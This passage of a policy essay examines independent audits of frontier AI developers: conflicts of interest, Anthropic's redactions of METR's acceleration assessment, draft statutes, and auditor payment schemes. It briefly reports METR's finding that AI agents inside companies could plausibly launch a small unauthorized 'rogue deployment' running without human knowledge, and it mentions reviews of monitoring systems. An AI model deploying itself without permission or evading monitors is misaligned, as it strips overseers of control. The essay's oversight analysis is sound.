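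Bak-Coleman argues that this last question is far too narrow, because it misses people who have just left the developer or are about to join it. One of the evaluators in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR had apparently disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's disclosures as the source, but a less forthcoming evaluator could have given the same answer without mentioning them. Scientific journals commonly ask about recent interests as well as current ones, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could easily do the same and add a question about job offers.

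Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator who wants the developer to invite it back has a reason to be lenient, even if it has no financial tie to the company. This is harder to fix with a checklist, but a contract that guaranteed access for several years, whatever the evaluator found, would reduce the pressure.

Outsiders can't complete the checklist on behalf of an evaluator that doesn't use it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) drew on AEF-1 and public documents to study twelve evaluation projects. Because the contracts were not public, the researchers had to judge access and independence from observable signs.

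### The access statement

Every audit report should therefore state, close to its conclusion, what access the auditor had. METR did a simple version of this in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, listing the kinds of evidence it had received, such as test results and the observed behaviour of deployed models. Readers also need to know what the auditor did not see.

For the Hugging Face review, such a statement might have begun like this:

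*Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. We could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. AI agents did much of our analysis, and they are less reliable than human researchers.*

It should then say which employees the researchers spoke to, who chose them, and whether anyone else was in the room. It should list what the researchers asked for but did not get, along with the company's reasons. If people checked the AI agents' work, it should give the error rate they found.

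The statement should also explain how each gap affects the conclusion. For example, investigators who saw only some of an agent's logs could report finding no other break-ins in those logs, but should add that they could not rule out others elsewhere.

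## Who decides what the public reads

Even an auditor with good access may not be free to publish what it learns. The developer usually sees a finding before the public does. Depending on the agreement, the developer may be able to stop the report, remove parts of it, or refuse to confirm a fact the report depends on.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the clearest example of this process. From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. It chose the question because a large speed-up could suddenly produce extreme and risky abilities.

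Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the evidence it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The evidence included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic held back relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis.

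METR reached four main conclusions:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
- AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.
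- Faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up. METR was confident of this.
- METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident that it had understood the bottlenecks correctly.

### From a hundred pages to the public version

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the report's findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

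METR's finding about bottlenecks was published without most of its support. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during its review as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so the public got a conclusion and a warning that METR was not sure of it. Readers cannot see which details changed METR's view or judge whether more details might have changed it again.

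METR could give more public support for the finding about speed. It could cite Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR could also discuss models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the public version covers three of these models, whose training ended between July and October.

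The public version omits most of METR's strongest evidence but includes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A competitor can learn from test scores that a method worked, but not what the method was. Redactions with this aim therefore tend to remove the causes of progress from a report but leave the results. This makes AI progress harder to forecast, because whether the speed-up continues depends on its causes.

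Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and made METR's work harder to check. He said that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was studying. Both reasons are plausible, but they justify the same deletions, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would have removed for safety reasons alone.

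Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it all together. METR therefore told readers that its report did not make the evidence transparent, and that they would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal for questions this important.

### Whether readers are better off

The best argument that METR's work helped the public comes from Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

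METR read both versions for a separate review, which it also released on 5 November. From figures in the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was consistent with that number but also with 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a correction that nobody outside the company could have made without seeing the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

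METR's unreleased evidence also raised the estimate. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the public could not use, so no outsider could have reproduced it.

METR's staff had also thought a marked speed-up would be surprising, since research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of those on the project concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. When evidence persuades people who doubted a conclusion, readers have some reason to think it is good, even if they can't see it.

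However, METR's staff disagreed among themselves, and a second team with the same files might have reached a different answer. Outside researchers cannot test other interpretations of the hidden evidence or combine it with what they know about other developers. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish the main figure is not strong evidence of candour. KSL reports that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month, and some investors would be pleased to hear that it was improving its models twice as fast.

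Readers may also give hidden evidence too much weight. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it was free to publish only part of its case, and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but METR said that much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, so a reader who assumes that every redaction hides decisive evidence will be too confident.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more broadly against relying on private judgment. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity, six weeks before the assessment came out. She argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is still at an early stage. Developers do not make standard claims that an auditor could simply verify, and researchers have not settled on methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. They cannot develop those methods, or safety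 standards based on them, if they have to rely on opaque judgments. On this argument, redaction does more damage in AI than in accounting, where shareholders can accept an accountant's opinion without seeing the files partly because accountants worked out their methods in the open over many years.

Readers clearly know more about the speed of progress than they did from Anthropic's August report alone. They have a rough number, a range that shows how uncertain it is, and a correction to what the company had told them. They also have a well-informed group's opinion on whether progress will keep accelerating, though the group admits it may have missed something. Both benefits depended on METR's right to tell readers about the redactions. Without it, readers would have seen a thinner report and assumed that it contained METR's whole case.

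### What other agreements allow

The November assessment did not follow the terms that Anthropic announced in October for embedded evaluators. McCandlish said it had begun well before that programme and was separate from it. Under the October terms, Anthropic can redact METR's reports but not veto them. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the permitted redactions include the three kinds of information Anthropic already withholds from METR, such as model architecture.

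Most evidence about what drives Anthropic's progress seems to fall outside those three categories, so a similar report under the new terms might keep much more of it. But the list may be incomplete, and if Anthropic can also redact details of computing power and training, the next assessment could lose the same evidence as the last one. In its October announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public, and the extent of the redactions will show how much of the evidence it meant them to share.

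Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier have publication rights similar to METR's. Those in the lowest tier need approval to publish, but this does not always stop publication, and SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report.

These terms resulted from bargaining. Reuters reported in the week of the announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR may have been able to insist on better terms because it is well known and does not take payment from developers. A small firm that needed the contract would have less bargaining power.

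METR had negotiated a different arrangement for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The companies had to approve the release of their non-public evidence but had no editorial control over the report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the work gave METR access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also drew on incidents that companies had reported to it privately. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But it also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it.

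These terms let a company withhold a fact without changing METR's judgment. Withholding a fact can still weaken a finding, because an auditor who cannot publish the evidence for a claim may state it more cautiously. METR's summary gives its main conclusions about the four companies as a group. Companies may be more willing to release evidence that nobody can trace to them, but then readers cannot tell which company had the problem.

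The summer pilot at OpenAI gave readers much less. Researchers from METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page internal report on OpenAI's monitoring system, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could also require redactions that the researchers were not free to disclose, so readers of the summary have no way to know whether it has gaps that should make them trust it a little less. METR posted its account on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended, according to its *Updates* page.

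Apollo Research can use what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so Apollo can lose a finding before it has written anything. Suppose an engineer says that a manager switched off a monitor to meet a deadline, and nobody wrote this down. The rule protects the manager if the engineer is mistaken, but if the engineer is right, the finding will probably go unreported, because OpenAI would have to confirm an accusation against itself. A fairer rule would let Apollo report how many relevant statements OpenAI had declined to confirm and, in general terms, what they were about.

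### What the statutes provide

The Illinois Act gives the public a summary of each compliance audit. An accurate summary could mention a deviation without saying whether it was a late form or a skipped safety test.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the developer to publish both a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. For an adequacy assessment by an IVO, the licensed auditor, the developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risks, public safety, national security or personal privacy. It would have to describe the nature of the redactions and justify them in the public version.

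Officials would see more than the public. The IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not redact the department's copy first. The department and the Attorney General could also demand the supporting materials. If either thought a redaction was too broad, the department would have 30 days to review it. A state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could also ask for a review.

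If an IVO had written METR's November report under this bill, the public might have read almost the same version. Most of what Anthropic removed would probably count as trade secrets, and the bill does not require anyone to weigh a trade secret against the public's need to know. But the department could have checked the report's reasoning against the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that, at present, Congress should subpoena Anthropic if it wants to see the full report.

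The bill has other gaps. An IVO could not request a review of a redaction, though it could refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could request one. Journalists could not get the full report through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts these reports from disclosure.

More surprisingly, the public could spend months relying on a favourable finding that an IVO had withdrawn. An IVO that decided its earlier finding was no longer valid would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the department and the developer, but the duty to publish covers only the regular reports, which may be six months apart.

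The rules for compliance audits are looser. The developer could redact on similar grounds, but the bill does not limit redactions to what is reasonably necessary or provide a way to dispute them. The bill is also unclear about what officials would see. One clause requires the developer to send the department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, while another gives the department and the Attorney General access to a redacted audit report. The department could settle some of this through regulations.

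### A better rule for redactions

A good rule for redactions would start with a fixed list of grounds that the auditor and the company agree on before the work begins. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which put almost no limit on what it could remove, since nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public. Redacting trade secrets needs a further test, because much of the useful evidence is also commercially valuable.

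METR has already used a suitable test. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained five redactions. METR considered whether publishing each passage would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, and concluded that all five would. The November redactions would fail this test because they removed the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish could reply that publishing that evidence would harm everyone, because it would help other developers go faster. That is a serious argument, and someone other than the developer should decide whether it is right.

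The rule should also require a log of redactions. The March review shows how useful one can be. A footnote marked each redaction and gave the reason, which was intellectual property in four cases and public safety in the fifth. METR pointed out that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that "public safety and operational security" would have been a better label for the fifth. These corrections are small, but they show readers that METR compared the labels with the hidden text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR could do the same for Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report because it had both drafts.

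A log of redactions should be published whether or not a reader asks for it. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online comment. The redacted material included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He repeated that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. That was reassuring, but anyone who read only the evaluation would have missed the list.

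An entry in the log might read like this invented one:

*Page 41: two paragraphs and a chart on the cost of training runs. Ground: trade secret. This evidence is our main reason for expecting progress to continue for a year. We proposed publishing the chart without its scale, and the company refused.*

The log should cover both text the company removed and important evidence the auditor left out because it expected the company to object. Otherwise the two sides could agree on omissions in advance and publish a report with no redactions. METR's table in the November assessment partly meets this requirement because it is organised by evidence rather than by deleted passages.

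The auditor needs the right to object in public, as METR now has at Anthropic. An objection is most useful if the auditor can say how much the missing evidence mattered, for example that it would have been far less confident without that evidence. If the auditor can say only that it disagrees, readers will not know whether the dispute is about a product name or the main reason for the conclusion.

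Some redacted material is too sensitive even to describe, so a log of redactions and a public objection will not always be enough. An official should receive the full report when the developer does, as the FRONTIER Act provides, and have the power to restore what the developer should not have removed. The auditor should be able to request a review by the official directly, because the auditor knows best which redactions matter.

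Finally, the rule needs a deadline. METR published its November assessment a week after finishing the work, so even heavy redaction need not take long. Ten weeks passed after the OpenAI pilot, which is a long time when developers change their models and monitoring so often. Thirty days after the auditor submits its report seems reasonable. If the two sides are still arguing by then, the developer should publish everything not in dispute and mark the rest.

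Redactions should also expire. A training method that gives one developer an advantage this year may be common knowledge in two, leaving little reason to hide it. The FRONTIER Act would make developers and IVOs keep the unredacted reports for at least five years, but it would never require anyone to publish them. An official could review each commercial redaction after a year and release whatever no longer needs protection, so other researchers could check whether the auditor had read the evidence correctly.

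## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can influence the report long before anyone argues over redactions, even without bribes or threats. An audit consists largely of judgment calls, such as whether an odd test result deserves another week of work or whether a gap in the records is worth mentioning. An auditor who hopes for another contract may decide a few of these in the developer's favour while sincerely believing each decision was right.

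If a company can choose which audit reports to publish, the public can get a biased picture even when every auditor is impartial. The strong auditor in the earlier worked example finds 60% of serious problems and publishes them all. If 30% of models have a serious problem, a clean report from this auditor lowers the chance that a model has one to about 15%. But if the company can hire three such auditors and publish only the most favourable report, the public learns of a problem only when all three find it, which happens 0.6³, or about 22%, of the time. A clean report then lowers the chance of a problem only to about 25%, even though all three auditors reported honestly. This assumes that the auditors miss problems independently of one another. If they tended to miss the same problems, hiring several would help the company less.

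Repeat business has a similar effect over a longer period. A company can keep an auditor who finds little and replace one who finds a lot, so lenient auditors gain business even if no auditor becomes more lenient.

Auditors who take no money can still depend on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that bad publicity adds to the pressure to soften a report. A company hurt by a candid report has less reason to invite evaluators back.

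### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. The policy analyst Keller Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's analyst doubted a bundle deserved AAA, the safest rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified these agencies, but an agency that refused the business lost market share immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened its survival.

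Scholl's piece is a short polemic, but research supports it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of rating agencies. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged bundled debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

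In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront. An agency that already has its fee loses less by giving a disappointing rating, though it may still lose the next deal. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the firms they rated. Reformers also discussed assigning agencies at random, but issuers can still generally choose and pay the agency that rates them. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

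### The Gujarat experiment

They had run an experiment to test such a reform. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire private firms to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. By 2009 plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

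Gujarat already had several of the usual safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could decertify it for false reports. Regulators, auditors and plant operators told the researchers that the system still produced unreliable information.

The researchers studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years, with four changes:

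- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

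Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

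Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The average difference also partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

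We cannot tell from the experiment which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all four. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. When it began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after allowing for trends. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so another change at the same time could explain part of the rise. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can pick a lenient one, and if nobody repeats the readings, a plant can secretly pay the auditor extra.

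Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them. This largely rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted better auditors. The comparison is the most useful result for AI because it shows that the terms an auditor works under can matter even when its staff and skills stay the same.

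The size of the effect in Gujarat may not carry over to frontier AI. Many of the Gujarat auditors were apparently inventing numbers, which is much worse than anything known about frontier AI evaluators. They were also easy to catch, because a second team could measure the same chimney a few days later. Nobody has a comparable way to check an evaluator's estimate of the risk from an AI model.

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

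Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models, also helps sell them. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would attack and evaluate Claude models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

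A serious finding by Faculty could therefore embarrass colleagues who have just advised a bank to adopt Claude. Even if the two groups never speak, they work for the same firm, whose leaders want both contracts to go well. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluations, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton signed the September letter on evaluators. One of its minimum conditions is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, and Accenture does not meet it.

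Accenture does have reasons to be honest. If Faculty missed a flaw that later harmed a bank, the bank might stop trusting Accenture's other advice. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* says the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Anthropic also argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations, which is plausible. There is no public evidence that Faculty has softened a finding, but readers of a favourable Faculty report cannot tell how much the commercial relationship contributed to it. The two companies also made a poor start by not mentioning the conflict in their press releases.

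An auditor's financial dependence on a client is hard to measure, as the billion-dollar figures show. If Anthropic spent its whole billion on Accenture's evaluations, it would pay about $200 million a year. That would be a small share of Accenture's revenue, but it could be most of Faculty's. Under a rule that covered only the parent company, this might not count as a problem, even if Faculty's managers could not afford to lose the client.

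### METR's ties

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations and taking no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' models. It still discloses that this free computing power and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported. METR also shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs "required skills and potential bias".

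David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Sacks had also dismissed outside assessments in general, so he was hardly a neutral critic, but relying on donations does not guarantee an evaluator's independence. A donor with shares in a developer might want findings that favor the developer, while a donor who wants AI development to stop might prefer damaging ones. An evaluator funded by donations should therefore publish the names of its main donors and their significant stakes in AI companies.

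METR's record gives some reassurance. It said that Anthropic's August report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, in the same autumn that METR was negotiating for more access. An evaluator too worried about its access would probably not have said so. Still, outsiders see only what METR decided to publish, so they cannot tell whether it softened other criticisms.

Other evaluators may find it harder to be blunt. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit they watch what they say because they want the developers to "let us back in". The remark is second-hand and the evaluators are anonymous, but evaluators with this worry would probably not be willing to give their names. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining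 power.

Anthropic's system of access tiers may unintentionally add to the pressure. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. A new evaluator must therefore satisfy Anthropic before it can criticise the company without needing its approval. Anthropic could reduce this problem by fixing in advance the conditions for moving up a tier, such as a clean security record and two completed projects, and letting an outsider decide whether the evaluator has met them.

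### Limits on interests, fees and job moves

The simplest remedy is to ban the worst conflicts. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also say that an auditor's pay should not depend on its findings. Both rules are sensible and easy to adopt, but neither would do much about an auditor who owns no shares and charges a flat fee but wants the contract renewed. The second rule should be worded to forbid a bonus for a favourable report but allow one for accuracy, as in Gujarat.

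Another rule limits how much an auditor can earn from one client. In other industries, the usual benchmark is 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. Frontier AI has too few developers for this to work easily. An auditor whose only work was auditing the six companies in the White House accord, and who earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its revenue from each company. To stay under the limit, it would need work from outside the frontier companies. A higher limit might be more realistic for a small specialist, with public disclosure of each client's share.

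Protecting trade secrets can make this dependence worse. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A large organisation could assign a separate team to each developer, but if the rule covered whole organisations, a small evaluator would have to rely on one developer for nearly all its frontier work.

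Cooling-off periods address personal ties by making people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. A former employee of the developer may be reluctant to criticise old colleagues, and an evaluator who hopes to join the developer has a reason to impress its managers. A two-year wait would remove most of the temptation, but in AI it would also exclude many of the people who understand the newest systems.

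Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist evaluation groups and government institutes employed only a few hundred people who focused on frontier AI. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. Many also hold shares in private AI companies that they cannot easily sell at short notice.

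Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, under a lead auditor with no such ties. For example, a recently departed employee could explain how the developer's training logs work, while others decided whether the logs showed a problem. The arrangement fails if the lead auditor just signs what the former employee writes. The audit report could reduce that risk by naming who made each important judgment.

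Over a few years, training would help more than exceptions. Security testers, biologists and engineers from other safety-critical industries could learn enough about frontier models to do useful parts of an audit. The billions that Anthropic and Accenture promise could pay for much of this training. But if the money is spent mainly on training people to work for Accenture on Anthropic's systems, the field will gain experts, but few independent ones.

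### Pooled funding and assigned auditors

Many people on different sides of the debate want developers to stop paying their auditors directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared pool. Anthropic says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, an idea it included in its June policy framework. For now it is paying Accenture itself because it considers the work urgent. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model, and a pool with steady income could provide one.

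A small levy on developers could fund audits. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $5 million a year from a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue. By the rough estimates of Brundage and colleagues, that would pay for several audits at their second level of assurance. A levy fixed by law would also be safer than voluntary contributions, which a company unhappy with the auditors could threaten to withdraw.

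But pooled money only partly solves the problem if each company still chooses its auditor. An auditor paid from the pool earns nothing from a developer that picks someone else, so it still has a reason to please developers. This is why random assignment was important in the Gujarat design. A public body could do the same for AI by choosing at random among qualified auditors and letting the developer object only on listed grounds, such as a security risk or a conflict of interest.

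With so few auditors, the draw might be fairly predictable. If only two organisations can assess a model's biological capabilities, a developer has a good idea who will be chosen, and either auditor can expect to be chosen again. The body could still fix the length and fee of each appointment in advance and forbid the developer from ending it early without cause. An auditor with a three-year appointment would then have little to fear from publishing a bad finding, at least in the first two years.

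Public assignment also gives politicians a way to interfere. A government that chose auditors directly could exclude critics of its AI policy or of a favoured company, and the Trump administration had already shown that it distrusted the likely evaluators. Choosing auditors at random from a list with published entry criteria would make this harder, though officials could still manipulate the criteria. The public body would also need enough expertise to judge whether an auditor is qualified.

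### Putting an insurer's money at risk

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, objects that most plans for independent verification organisations would let developers choose and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance and having insurers pay the auditors instead. An insurer that accepted a lenient audit would risk losing its own capital, so it would have an interest in an accurate one. Brundage and colleagues also consider insurers natural clients for auditors.

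Insurers may even care more about some precautions than their customers do. A blog post from LawAI, the same institute, gives the example of fire. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but the homeowner has little reason to pay for their protection. A company that insures most of the street benefits when the neighbours are protected too. Similarly, an insurer that covered several developers and many of their customers would benefit if one developer prevented an accident that could spread to the others.

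This reasoning is weaker for the largest catastrophes, because no insurer would cover the whole loss. For example, a model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion in damage, with an insurance policy that pays at most $10 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $1 billion a year, but it would reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $5 million. If the safeguard cost $100 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. Insurance gives much better incentives for losses that an insurer can pay in full, such as those from a break-in at a customer's network.

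Insurers would also need to learn to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how those models are governed, or whether the controls customers claim to have are real. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without developing ways to verify their customers' security. A law requiring insurance now might lead to high premiums, broad exclusions and very little auditing.

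An insurer could require a developer to give an auditor access as a condition of cover. This would be better than having an auditor the developer could dismiss. But the auditor's client would be the insurer, which might keep the report confidential to stop its competitors from using it. For the public to learn what the auditor found, the law would have to require publication as well as insurance.

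### Should auditors compete?

*Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, makes the main academic case for competition among auditors. Under their plan, the government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper ways to achieve those outcomes. Anthropic, Clark's employer, would be a customer in this market.

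The argument rests on how quickly AI changes. Legislators and agencies know less about frontier systems than the developers do, and any test they write into law may be obsolete before it takes effect. Competing specialists could keep improving their methods, and the threat of losing their licences should keep them honest. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that a market for oversight would move expertise outside the developers. Fathom, the nonprofit that Freedman runs, has turned the idea into model legislation and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

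Lawmakers have tried several versions besides the FRONTIER Act. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by an accredited private organisation. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot that allows up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

Scholl objects that verifiers would compete to issue certificates quickly and cheaply, because that is what developers want. A verifier that did more than the government's minimum would lose customers to one that did not. Buyers of AI products might not correct this. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because they could lose the building, but a company buying an AI system may care more about its features, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

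Scholl also notes that Fathom's version omits an important part of Hadfield and Clark's plan, the power of private regulators to impose meaningful penalties on a developer. In Fathom's version, according to Scholl, a verifier's only strong sanction is to refuse certification, which means giving up the client's fees. A verifier in that position will look for reasons to certify.

Supporters rely on the government to punish verifiers whose work fails in the real world, but catastrophes are too rare to reveal quickly which verifiers those are. A lenient verifier might approve four models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. After five years, the chance that none of its 20 models has caused one is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A strict verifier that approved as many models, each with a 0.1% chance, would have a clean record 98% of the time. The government would usually see two clean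 records and have no reason to prefer the strict verifier. It could learn more from smaller incidents if developers reported them.

Assigning auditors at random would remove the pressure to please clients. Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation, but that seems too pessimistic. Gujarat's random-assignment scheme attracted more auditors than it could use, and in its second year it paid them more for accuracy. They still had a reason to do better work, even though they could no longer compete for clients by offering more favorable reports.

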